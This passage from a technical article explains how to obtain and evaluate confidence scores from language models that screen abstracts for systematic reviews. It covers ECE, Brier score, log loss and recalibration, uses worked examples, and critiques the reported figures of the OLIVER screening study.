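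*TiAb Review Plugin* gives a hint of how often a model repeats the same mistakes in screening. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite at several temperatures, which control how random the output is. The model found 261 of 280 relevant records at temperatures from 0 to 0.5, and 259 at 1.0. If it missed mostly the same records each time, repeated runs would have flagged few of them. The totals can't confirm that, but a team can easily test it by running its own known relevant records ten times.

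Teams can no longer adjust the temperature on some models. OpenAI lists it as unsupported for GPT-6.2, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* states that setting it causes no error but has no effect. Answers may still vary between runs, but teams cannot control how much.

In the SimpleQA test, OpenAI also asked each question 100 times. Answers that a model gave more often were more likely to be right, and for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the frequency roughly matched the accuracy. More recent measurements suggest that sampling has only a small advantage over token probabilities. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different signals predicted whether Qwen3-4B, a small open model, could solve a maths problem in at least one of five attempts. Predictions were scored with macro F1, which averages performance on the solvable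 and unsolvable problems and is 1 for perfect prediction. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76. Agreement among five answers scored 0.78, and a variant that groups answers by meaning scored 0.75. Sampling therefore improved the score by at most 0.02 while using five times the computing. The result may not apply to screening, because a screening decision has only one possible wrong answer and a maths problem has many.

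### A separate classifier

A team can train a second, usually much simpler, model instead of using the language model's own signals. This classifier can predict either whether a record is relevant or whether the language model's decision is wrong.

Older ranking tools use relevance classifiers. The classifier in *TiAb Review Plugin* uses word counts from the labelled records, following the default method of ASReview, an open-source screening program. It runs in the browser for free. Because it doesn't share the language model's reasoning, it can give a high score to a record that the language model confidently excluded. Its typical error is to give a low score to a relevant study whose wording differs from that of the labelled ones. Its scores are also more useful for ranking records than as probabilities, because its method, Naive Bayes, treats related words as independent evidence, which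 pushes its estimates towards 0 or 1.

An error predictor needs examples of the language model's errors, and a single review contains few. In the earlier example, six of the 1,752 exclusions were wrong. If the team labels 200 exclusions at random, the sample has a 48% chance of containing none of the six, and a classifier cannot learn to recognize errors from zero examples or one. The team would have to train it on errors from other reviews and hope that they are similar. Kadavath and colleagues had this difficulty in 2022 when they trained language models to predict whether their own answers would be correct. The predictions worked well on familiar kinds of questions but were poorly calibrated on new ones.

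The classifier's inputs also matter. Alves and Vermeersch tested a trained scorer that used the model's internal state during answering, and it ranked answers well. Yang and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that also reads the internal state, but theirs used information only from the question. It scored 0.71 on the maths problems, compared with 0.85 for a model they trained to assess itself. Commercial interfaces don't give access to the internal state, so teams using them are limited to what they can observe, such as the abstract's length, the model's stated confidence or the agreement between runs.

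### Training the model to report its confidence

Models often learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a wild guess costs nothing and the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtract a penalty for the gap between *q* and the result:

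reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

Suppose the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. A stated confidence of 0.95 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27. A stated confidence of 0.70 lowers it to 0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70², or 0.21. For any true chance *p*, the average penalty is smallest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*. The average reward is then *p*², so choosing the answer most likely to be right still earns the most reward. Damani and colleagues report better calibration with no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions that were not in the training data, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

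Yang and colleagues used a simpler reward. Their model decides before answering whether to attempt a problem or pass it to a stronger model. It earns +1 if that decision matches its record on the problem and −1 if not. The model therefore learns to make a yes-or-no decision, but doesn't give a probability on which to set a cutoff. In the comparison of signals, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.80, slightly above the 0.78 for five-run agreement, and used only about 151 tokens per problem. The advantage was less consistent on science questions, where other training methods sometimes did as well or better.

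Their results also show how training can go wrong. When they trained Qwen3-4B to output only the label, it kept 13% of its original maths performance. Another version, trained on explanations from a stronger model, predicted success on 82.4% of problems, close to the true rate of 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its predictions were correct, fewer than if it had always predicted success.

Few review teams will train a model themselves, and those using a commercial one depend on how its developer trained it. This kind of training also needs many questions with answers that a program can check. Past reviews could supply these questions, but their screening decisions contain human errors, and the model would learn to be confident in those errors too.

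The methods compare as follows.

| Source of the score | Access needed | Added cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | An open-weight model, or an interface that returns them, often only with reasoning off | Almost none | Near 0 or 1 after reasoning, even when the reasoning is wrong |
| Stated number | Any model | A few tokens per record | High, round values with many ties |
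| Repeated sampling | Any model | One full run per sample | A mistake made in every run looks certain |
| Relevance classifier | Labelled records from the review | People's time for labelling | Low scores for relevant studies with unusual wording |
| Error predictor | Labelled examples of the model's errors, and ideally its internal state | Labelling and training | Too few errors to learn from in one review, and poor calibration on new material |
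| Training the model itself | A model the team can retrain, and many questions with known answers | A full training run | Damage to the model's other abilities, or confidence that does not carry over to screening |

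## Expected Calibration Error and related measures, with a worked example

A team that has obtained a confidence score can test it on a labelled sample. The usual measure of calibration is Expected Calibration Error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The team sorts the model's decisions into groups of similar confidence, known as bins, and finds the gap in each one. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more decisions:

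ECE = sum over all bins of (decisions in the bin / all decisions) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model screens 1,000 records, of which 20 are relevant, and writes only three confidence values.

| Confidence | Decisions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of decisions | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 900 | 882 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.027 |
| 0.85 | 80 | 56 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.012 |
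| 0.60 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.042, so the model's confidence is off by about four percentage points on average. ECE does not show the direction of the error. In this example, the model is underconfident at 0.95 and overconfident at 0.85 and 0.60. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, shows where on the scale the errors occur and in which direction. Points on the diagonal are well calibrated, points above it are underconfident and points below it are overconfident. The diagram does not show how many decisions each point represents, so a study should print the counts beside it.

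The team now has people check the 100 records with a confidence of 0.85 or 0.60. If the checkers make no mistakes, they correct 35 of the model's 53 errors, and accuracy rises from 94.7% to 98.2%. But suppose the decisions break down as follows:

| Confidence | Relevant, kept | Relevant, excluded | Irrelevant, kept | Irrelevant, excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 876 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 2 | 22 | 53 |
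| 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Only three of the 35 corrections recover a relevant record. The other 32 remove irrelevant records that the model had kept, which someone would have discarded at the full-text stage anyway. Eight relevant records remain among the exclusions at 0.95, so the check raises recall from 45% to 60%. Because ECE counts a wrongly excluded study the same as an unnecessary inclusion, it would still be 0.042 if all 18 errors in the top group were irrelevant records wrongly kept, but recall after the check would then be 100%.

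### How ECE became the standard measure

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) credits ECE to a 1997 paper by Foster and Vohra. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues did much to make it popular in machine learning with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which took the version with bins from a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. They used it to show that neural networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated. On one set of photographs, a five-layer network with a 1998 design had an ECE of 4.9%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had 16.5%. For most of their models and datasets, ECE was between 4% and 10%.

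Guo and colleagues suggest that networks become poorly calibrated because, even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the network's probabilities worsened.

Two of Guo and colleagues' datasets had an ECE below 1%, but both were easy, with error rates of 2% and 3%. They point out that ECE was about as large relative to the error rate on these datasets as on the others. Screening has the same problem, since high accuracy is easy to achieve when few records are relevant. A model that is right 98% of the time and always writes a confidence of 1.00 has an ECE of 0.02, less than half that of the model above, yet its confidence scores are useless for choosing what to check because they are all the same. *Fact-Checking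 with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) gives the same warning about language models but still reports ECE because it is easy to interpret and other studies use it.

### Bins and sample size

ECE depends on how the team draws the bins, even when the model is unchanged. With ten bins of equal width, the three confidence values in the example fall into separate bins and ECE is 0.042. With five bins, 0.95 and 0.85 share a bin, the underconfidence of one partly cancels the overconfidence of the other, and ECE falls to 0.018. With a single bin, it is 0.012. *Rethinking Evaluation Metric for Probability Estimation Models Using Esports Data* (2023) notes that a different number of bins can even change which of several models looks best calibrated.

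Too many bins cause a different problem. Each holds so few decisions that chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 20 decisions at a confidence of 0.60, we expect 12 to be right, but the actual number varies, and the average gap is about 0.09. Since ECE ignores the sign of each gap, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times with 200 decisions and 15 bins, and it regularly appeared to have a large calibration error. In another simulation, they needed more than 10,000 decisions to detect a miscalibration of two percentage points. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above ten points. A team that labels 200 records therefore can't conclude much from an ECE of 0.04.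 ECE is usually biased upward when the model is close to calibrated, but it can be biased downward if wide bins let errors cancel.

Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of decisions give more accurate estimates of calibration error than bins of equal width. The resulting measure, equal-size-bin calibration error, measures the same thing as ordinary ECE. Equal-size bins help most when scores crowd near 1, because equal-width bins then put nearly all decisions in the top bin. To choose the number of bins, they propose adding bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this rule for language models.

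Equal-size bins don't work well for confidence scores that a model writes, because many scores are tied. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 decisions have the same score, so any way of dividing them among bins is arbitrary. Treating each distinct value as its own bin, as the table above does, is simpler and avoids that choice.

Continuous scores, such as token probabilities, have no such natural groups. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a proof that no method, however much data it has, can estimate their true calibration error accurately in every case without some assumption, such as that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. They propose sorting the decisions by score and multiplying each decision's error by its neighbour's, where the error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the score. If the model is calibrated, neighbouring errors are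 unrelated and their products average about zero. If the model is overconfident in some part of the scale, neighbouring errors there both tend to be negative, so their products tend to be positive. The average product estimates the squared calibration error without bins. It can't overestimate that error on average, but it can miss miscalibration that changes direction very quickly along the scale.

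Maximum calibration error takes the largest gap in any bin instead of the average, and Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses. In the example it is 0.15. It is even more sensitive to small bins than ECE. Only 20 decisions have a confidence of 0.60, and nine of them are right, so the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0.23 to 0.68. Because this interval includes 0.60, the gap may be due to chance. The gap at 0.85 is equally large but is based on 80 decisions, so it probably isn't due to chance.

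### Correctness of the decision or relevance of the record

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin even when every score in it is identical. In the example, the model kept 16 records at a confidence of 0.95, and 6 of them were relevant, so it was right 38% of the time. It excluded 884 records at the same confidence and was right about 99.1% of them. Its confidence was far too high for the inclusions and slightly too low for the exclusions, but its combined accuracy was 98%, which leaves a gap of only 0.03.

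The cancellation disappears if the team measures the calibration of relevance probabilities instead. Inclusions at 0.95 confidence stay at 0.95, while exclusions at 0.95 confidence become 0.05, so they fall into different bins. ECE for the same model rises to 0.079, almost twice as high. The model's relevance probabilities add up to about 99, but only 20 records are relevant.

This second version is a form of class-wise calibration. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) defines a model as class-wise calibrated if, for each class, the probability it gives to that class matches how often the class occurs among items given that probability. In screening, this means that 5% of the records with a relevance probability of 0.05 are relevant. With only two classes, the calibration error is the same for "relevant" and "irrelevant", so one number is enough.

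Screening studies don't always measure calibration against the same target. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025) had models write a confidence in each decision and compared it with whether the decision was correct. For a tool that outputs an inclusion probability, it would be more natural to compare that probability with whether the record is relevant. The same model could have an ECE of 0.04 in one study and 0.08 in another because the targets differ, so comparing published values is risky unless both studies state the target.

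### The Brier score and log loss

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) defines the Brier score as the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so it requires no bins. Damani and colleagues used the same penalty in training. A right decision at 0.95 adds 0.05², or 0.0025, and a wrong one adds 0.95², or about 0.90. The average over the 1,000 decisions is 0.042, which matches the ECE only by coincidence. The best possible score is zero, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25.

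The total is the same whether the target is the correctness of the decision or the relevance of the record. If the model excludes a relevant record with 0.95 confidence, the error is 0.95 either way, because the true values are 0 for correctness and 1 for relevance, and the model gave 0.95 and 0.05.

The Brier score answers the question of how close the probabilities are to the outcomes, which depends on calibration and discrimination together. A decomposition separates them. When all decisions in a group share one confidence value, the score splits exactly into two parts:

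Brier score = average of (confidence − accuracy)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Both averages weight each group by its size. The first part measures miscalibration, and the second, often called refinement, is what would remain if the team replaced each confidence value with the accuracy observed at that value. In the example, the two parts are 0.003 and 0.039, so correcting the three confidence values could improve the score by only about 7%. If the team groups by relevance probability, which keeps inclusions and exclusions apart, the parts are 0.025 and 0.017, so recalibrating the two kinds of decision separately would help much more.

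*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends the miscalibration part as an alternative to ECE that needs no bins. Its definition doesn't use bins, but estimating it from continuous scores does require them, because the team still has to work out the accuracy at each confidence level. The miscalibration part is the same squared error that Chatterjee and Barber discuss, and it has the same limits.

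A low Brier score doesn't imply good calibration, and scores from different reviews are not comparable. Hoessly shows that stating a probability 0.1 too high adds only 0.01 to the expected score, while the difficulty of the data can affect the score much more. In simulations, predictions equal to the true probabilities had a median score of 0.168 on one dataset, while predictions 0.1 too high had a median of 0.064 on another where the outcome was rarer. A team can partly account for difficulty by comparing its model with a constant forecast equal to prevalence, which scores prevalence minus prevalence squared. Across the eight drug reviews mentioned earlier, that benchmark would range from 0.016 to 0.197.

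Log loss, or negative log-likelihood, averages the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. It is similar to the Brier score but penalises confident errors much more. The penalty for a wrong decision is 3.0 at a confidence of 0.95, 4.6 at 0.99, 6.9 at 0.999 and infinite at 1.00. A single error at 1.00 makes the average infinite, so software usually replaces 1.00 with a slightly lower value, which a study should report. In the example, log loss is 0.168, and the 18 errors at 0.95 account for about a third of it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that ECE is easier to interpret because it lies between 0 and 1, while log loss has no upper limit. Some researchers report both, including Chan, He and Verspoor (2025) in *Temperature-based calibration of pretrained language models for automated systematic review screening*.

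### A model that excludes everything

Suppose a second model excludes all 1,000 records, each with a confidence of 0.98. It is right 98% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it misses every relevant study.

| Measure | Question it answers | First model | Model that excludes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, correctness of the decision | How far is confidence from accuracy on average? | 0.042 | 0 |
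| Maximum calibration error | How large is the worst gap? | 0.15 | 0 |
| Class-wise ECE, relevance of the record | Do relevance probabilities match the share of relevant records? | 0.079 | 0 |
| Brier score | How close are the probabilities to the outcomes? | 0.042 | 0.020 |
| Log loss | How much probability went to what turned out to be true? | 0.168 | 0.098 |
| Recall before human checks | What share of relevant records did the model keep? | 45% | 0% |

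The useless model gets the better score on every measure except recall. The ECE result repeats the earlier example of the model that scored every record 0.03, and *JUCAL* (2026) and Pavlovic give similar examples. Many researchers recommend adding the Brier score or log loss for this reason, but that doesn't help here. Unlike ECE, both measures guarantee that the true probabilities get the best expected score. A model that gave those probabilities would therefore beat the constant forecast, but a model that is only partly informative may not. The first model loses because it confidently kept many irrelevant records, which the Brier score penalises as heavily as lost studies.

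Real reviews are often more lopsided than the example. One of the two reviews that Godhwani and Benrimoh used had 7,741 abstracts, of which 71 led to included studies. A model that excluded all 7,741 at a confidence of 0.991 would have an ECE of almost zero and a Brier score of 0.009.

Hartline and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Under every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing all of a model's predictions with their average never increases the calibration error and often reduces it. They designed a measure that removes this incentive by giving the true probabilities the best score on average. It splits the predictions into two bins at a random point, adds up the squared errors of the bin totals, and averages over all possible split points. But the error of any calibrated forecast, including a constant one, still approaches zero as the sample grows, so the new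 measure wouldn't expose the model that excludes everything either.

When one class is rare, an average over all records mostly describes the common class. In the example, irrelevant records make up 98% of the average. One remedy is to calculate the Brier score separately for relevant and irrelevant records. Among the 20 relevant records, the first model scores 0.46 and the model that excludes everything scores 0.96, so the first model now correctly ranks as better. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) attributes this stratified Brier score to Wallace and Dahabreh. *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data* (Wallace and Dahabreh, 2012) found that models gave members of the rare class probabilities that were too low, even when overall calibration looked good.

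*Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) points out that a model can get a perfect stratified score on the rare class by giving everything a probability of 1. The team therefore has to look at the scores for both classes, just as it has to look at recall and specificity together.

Splitting the records by their true class is also a poor way to measure calibration. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. For a model based on electronic health records, ECE averaged 1.4% overall but 60% among patients who had the condition, which they take as evidence of severe miscalibration. Their calculation appears to select patients by true diagnosis, which would produce a large figure even for a calibrated model. For example, the model that excludes everything gives each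 relevant record a relevance probability of 0.02. Among those records the true share is 1, so the gap is 0.98, although the model is perfectly calibrated. For one rare condition, they report an ECE of about 92% among patients who had it and 7% among those who didn't. Forecasting 7% for every patient would give 93% and 7%. Their figures probably reflect how poorly the models could tell patients apart more than how well calibrated they were.

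### Measures for choosing what people check

A team that has people check low-confidence decisions needs the errors to be among them, so confidence must discriminate between wrong decisions and right ones. The AUC for detecting errors measures this directly. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong decision has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. The first model's AUC is 0.80 overall but only 0.61 among exclusions, because 8 of the 11 wrong exclusions have the same confidence as 876 right ones. The overall figure is higher mostly because the model kept irrelevant records with low confidence. For the model that excludes everything, all scores are tied, so the AUC is 0.5.

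A risk-coverage curve shows what a given amount of checking achieves. Coverage is the share of decisions that the team accepts automatically, and risk is the error rate among them. The team starts with no checking, then sends decisions to people, least confident first, and records the risk at each step. For screening, the team should also plot recall. In this table, the last two rows before full checking differ only in how many of the 900 tied decisions people check. Those they check are chosen at random, so the figures in these two rows are averages.

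| Records checked | Coverage | Errors left | Error rate among unchecked records | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 53 | 5.3% | 45% |
| 20 | 98% | 42 | 4.3% | 50% |
| 100 | 90% | 18 | 2.0% | 60% |
| 550 | 45% | 9 | 2.0% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 | none left | 100% |

The first 100 checks remove two-thirds of the errors. After that, the error rate stops falling, because the model gives no information about which of the remaining decisions are wrong. People would have to check about 890 of the 1,000 records on average to reach 95% recall. A team that looked only at the error rate might stop after 100 checks.

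Sending uncertain cases to people doesn't always improve even the ordinary measures. When Lechuga López and colleagues withheld the least certain predictions, the AUC of a model that combined health records with chest X-rays averaged 0.705 over the curve, compared with 0.739 when it made every prediction. Some of the fall may come from AUC itself, which is unstable if withholding uncertain cases leaves very few patients with a rare condition. Still, the result is a good reason to draw the curve before relying on the cutoff.

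The team can also measure calibration among only the records the model excluded. This avoids the problem with splitting by true class, because the model's decision is known before anyone checks. It shows how many relevant records are among those nobody will read.

| Confidence in the exclusion | Exclusions | Relevant records lost | Share lost | Share implied by the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
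| 0.95 | 884 | 8 | 0.9% | 5% |
| 0.85 | 55 | 2 | 3.6% | 15% |
| 0.60 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 40% |

The model is underconfident at every confidence level. Its scores imply that 56 studies were wrongly excluded, but the actual number is 11. The scores rank the groups correctly, with more frequent errors at lower confidence, but most of the wrongly excluded studies are still in the highest-confidence group because it is so large.

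Small differences in accuracy matter in that group. If the exclusions at 0.95 were right 99.5% of the time instead of 99.1%, the model would lose about four relevant records there instead of eight, but ECE would barely change. Estimating such a small difference also takes many labels, because so few of the exclusions are wrong.

### What a study should report

The most useful thing a study can publish is a table of counts by confidence value, decision and reference standard, like the second table in this section. Readers can use it to calculate every measure described here, with whatever bins and target they prefer. For continuous scores, the study can publish the score, decision and label of each record. Madeyski and colleagues found that only 7 of 29 papers on screening with language models gave even the simplest version, the counts of correct and incorrect inclusions and exclusions.

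A study that reports ECE should state whether the target is the correctness of the decision or the relevance of the record, how many bins it used and how it chose their boundaries. It should also show the reliability diagram with the number of decisions in each bin. It should report any Brier score alongside the score of a constant forecast, or readers may take 0.02 as a sign of a good model. It should give all of these figures separately for each review, because pooling reviews with different prevalence can hide a review where the model did badly.

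For a team deciding what to check, the AUC among exclusions and the curve of recall against records checked are more informative than any calibration measure. The precision of both depends on the number of relevant records in the sample, which is often small, so they need confidence intervals. In the example, recall after checking is 60% (12 of 20 relevant records), with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%.

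## How well calibrated models are in screening, and what recalibration changes

Few screening studies report calibration. An exception is a December 2025 study by Godhwani and Benrimoh, which tested eight models on two completed reviews. One review covered the use of phones and wearable devices to track mental health (821 abstracts), and the other covered how many people have early symptoms before they develop psychosis (7,741 abstracts). The study's open-source program, OLIVER, prompts the model to check the eligibility criteria in order, include a record only if it meets all of them, and give a confidence between 0 and 1.

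Godhwani and Benrimoh scored the models against two reference standards. The first was the set of records that human reviewers sent to full-text screening (191 in the smaller review and 659 in the larger). The second was the set of studies in the final review (63 and 71). These are the results for the first:

| Model | Recall, smaller review | ECE, smaller review | Recall, larger review | ECE, larger review |
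|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 31% | 0.05 | not tested | not tested |
| gpt-5 | 57% | 0.08 | 21% | 0.06 |
| grok-4-fast | 59% | 0.18 | 15% | 0.23 |
| gpt-5-mini | 73% | 0.19 | 45% | 0.16 |
| gpt-5-nano | 81% | 0.25 | 15% | 0.35 |
| Gemini Flash | 73% | 0.28 | 7% | 0.15 |
| Claude Haiku | 68% | 0.45 | 14% | 0.35 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 55% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.68 |

In each review, the model with the lowest ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, missed most of the relevant records. Excluding all 7,741 records in the larger review would have been correct 91.5% of the time. gpt-5 was correct 92% of the time but missed 521 of the 659 relevant records. Its ECE would be low if it gave nearly every decision a confidence slightly above 0.9, because that is close to its accuracy. A high ECE doesn't indicate good recall either, since gpt-4o-mini had the first without the second.

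Missing a record at this stage does not always remove a study from the review. gpt-5-mini found all 63 of the studies finally included in the smaller review and 57 of the 71 in the larger one. But Claude Sonnet found only 33 of the 63, and gpt-5 found 37 of the 71.

When Godhwani and Benrimoh reorganised the larger review's criteria and told the models to lean towards inclusion, grok-4-fast's recall rose from 15% to 62%, but its calibration worsened, with ECE rising from 0.23 to 0.62. A team that changes its prompt therefore has to measure calibration again.

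### Pairs of models with averaged confidence

Godhwani and Benrimoh also tested pairs of models. One model, the actor, screens a record. The other, the critic, sees the record and the actor's decision and confidence, then gives its own. They tried three rules for combining the decisions: include the record if either model includes it, let the critic overrule the actor's inclusions, or include the record only if both models do. The pair's confidence is the average of the two models' confidence.

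At the full-text stage, the model pairs had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 to 0.12, compared with 0.16 to 0.35 for the same three models alone. The pairs found at least 60 of the 63 final studies in the smaller review but, depending on the pair and the rule, only 15 to 39 of the 71 in the larger one.

Averaging confidence in this way ignores what each model decided. If the actor includes a record with a confidence of 0.9 and the critic excludes it with 0.8, the average is 0.85, which makes the two models appear to nearly agree. Converting both scores to probabilities of relevance first gives 0.9 and 0.2, which average 0.55.

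It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from pairing. If a pair includes every record that either model includes, it can't find fewer relevant records than its actor. But gpt-5-mini found 57 of the 71 final studies alone and only 39 as the actor in such a pair. It must have made different decisions in the two tests, so something besides the addition of a critic changed.

### Which of the OLIVER figures hold up

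The ECE values for single models can't all be right. Changing the reference standard from full-text screening to final inclusion doesn't change the model's decisions or confidence scores. In the larger review, it changes the correct answer for only 588 of the 7,741 records, which the reviewers sent to full-text screening and later dropped. ECE is calculated by adding up the difference between the number of right decisions and the total confidence in each bin, then dividing by the number of records. Relabelling one record changes the sum by at most 1, so ECE can change by at most 588/7,741, or 0.076, but gpt-5's ECE went from 0.06 to 0.43.

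All ten single-model results in the larger review, including three with the modified prompt, moved by more than this limit. In the smaller review, the limit is 128/821, or 0.156, and seven of the eight models exceeded it even allowing for rounding. Of the 12 results for pairs, 11 stayed within the limits.

The appendix contains the criteria and the prompt but not the formula for ECE or the number of bins, so it does not explain the jumps in ECE. The AUC values suggest a possible cause. gpt-5-mini included all 63 final studies in the smaller review and correctly excluded 79% of the other records. If it never gave a confidence below 0.5, then every record it included should rank above every record it excluded on a scale of relevance probability, and its AUC should be at least 0.79. The reported value is 0.76. The calculation may have used the confidence scores without reversing them for exclusions,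 a problem that may also affect the AUC reported by Rahgozar and Mortezaagha. If Godhwani and Benrimoh reversed the scores for only some results, that could explain the changes in ECE as well, but this is a guess.

Some false-positive counts also differ between the text and the tables. For the first pair at the final stage of the smaller review, the text reports 265 false positives when either model could include a record and 112 when both had to agree, while the tables report 154 and 138. Requiring agreement therefore cuts false positives by more than half according to the text, but by only about a tenth according to the tables. For Claude Sonnet, the text reports 51 false positives and the table 45. The tables are probably right, because their precision figures match their counts.

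The low recall in the larger review is reliable because it comes from simple counts. ECE comparisons between models at the full-text stage are less certain. For example, gpt-5's accuracy of 92% and ECE of 0.06 in the larger review imply a Brier score below about 0.14 (the limit is slightly higher if the bins are wide), but the reported score is 0.21. Comparisons of single-model ECE between the two stages cannot be relied on. These figures do not establish that pairing improves calibration, though it may well do so.

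The paper also doesn't report whether confidence was lower for the missed studies than for the correct exclusions, which a team needs to know before it sends low-confidence exclusions to a person. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have better recall and calibration.

### Three ways to recalibrate

A team can correct poorly calibrated scores without changing the model by labeling a sample of records and using the scores and labels to fit a rule that turns each score into a more accurate probability. The usual methods are temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

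The first two work on log odds. For a relevance probability *p*, the log odds are *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 have log odds of −2.94, 0 and 2.94.

Temperature scaling divides the log odds by one number, the temperature *T*:

new log odds = *z* / *T*

A temperature above 1 moves all probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. The team picks the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled sample. Temperature scaling is popular for neural networks because it fits only one number and often works well. This temperature is separate from the setting of the same name that makes a language model's output more or less random.

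Platt scaling, also known as logistic scaling, uses two numbers:

new log odds = *a* + *b* × *z*

The slope *b* scales the log odds, as the temperature does, and the intercept *a* moves all the probabilities up or down together. The team can fit both by logistic regression, with the log odds as the input and the human labels as the outcome.

Isotonic regression replaces each score with the share of records at that score that turned out to be relevant, without assuming a formula. If a higher score has a lower share than the score below it, the method pools their records and gives both scores the combined share, so the new probabilities never fall as the scores rise.

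The following table shows the results of applying all three to the 1,000 records from the previous section's worked example, of which 20 are relevant. The best temperature is 0.85, and Platt scaling gives *a* = −2.72 and *b* = 0.65.

| Model's relevance probability | Records | Relevant | Share relevant | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
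| 0.95 | 16 | 6 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 0.85 | 25 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 55 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 884 | 8 | 0.009 | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Temperature scaling does badly here because nearly all the model's relevance probabilities are too high. Lowering them for the records the model excludes requires a temperature below 1. That raises the probabilities for the records it includes from 0.95 to 0.97, although only 38% of those records are relevant. Temperature scaling reduces the class-wise ECE only from 0.079 to 0.061, while Platt scaling reduces it to 0.005 because its intercept can lower every probability.

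Isotonic regression fits these records almost perfectly, partly because it copies chance variation. The 0.38 in the top row comes from 6 relevant records out of 16, a share with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 65%. The method also merged the scores of 0.40 and 0.60, so a team can no longer tell those records apart.

### How much labelled data each method needs

Temperature scaling needs the least data because it estimates only one number. Platt scaling needs enough relevant records to estimate the intercept. If 3% of records are relevant, a random sample of 200 contains about six relevant ones, and the overall level of the probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction. Isotonic regression needs the most data because it estimates the share of relevant records separately for each part of the scale. A common rule of thumb is at least 1,000 labelled records, but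 that may be too few if only 20 or 30 of them are relevant.

If a team labels equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant records to get more out of its effort, for example from an earlier review, the intercept will be wrong unless the team corrects for the balanced sampling. In the example, a balanced sample would contain all 20 relevant records and only 20 of the 980 irrelevant ones, which would make the odds of relevance 49 times too high.

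The team also has to test the new probabilities on records it did not use for fitting. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of models that predict kidney disease, fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on one part of the data and measured ECE on another. *Calibrating Large Language Model Probabilities to Achieve Target Recall*, which applied isotonic regression to screening, used 20% of the records for fitting, 20% for choosing a cutoff and 60% for testing. With that split, a review with 60 relevant records would have only about 12 for fitting and 12 for choosing the cutoff.

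"Calibration" sometimes has another meaning in this literature. Wang and colleagues use it to mean choosing the cutoff that reaches a preset recall, which leaves the scores unchanged.

### What changes after recalibration

Recalibrating the scores cannot improve a poor ranking. In the example, the 884 records at 0.05 still share one score after recalibration, so a person who checks the least certain exclusions finds the same studies as before.

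Recalibration can change the order of checking if the team puts inclusions and exclusions in one queue. Before recalibration, the model was 95% confident in both its top inclusions and its largest group of exclusions. Platt scaling gives those inclusions only a 31% chance of being right, so they move to the front of the queue and the exclusions go to the back. The new order better reflects where the errors are, but people spend time checking records that someone would read at the full-text stage anyway.

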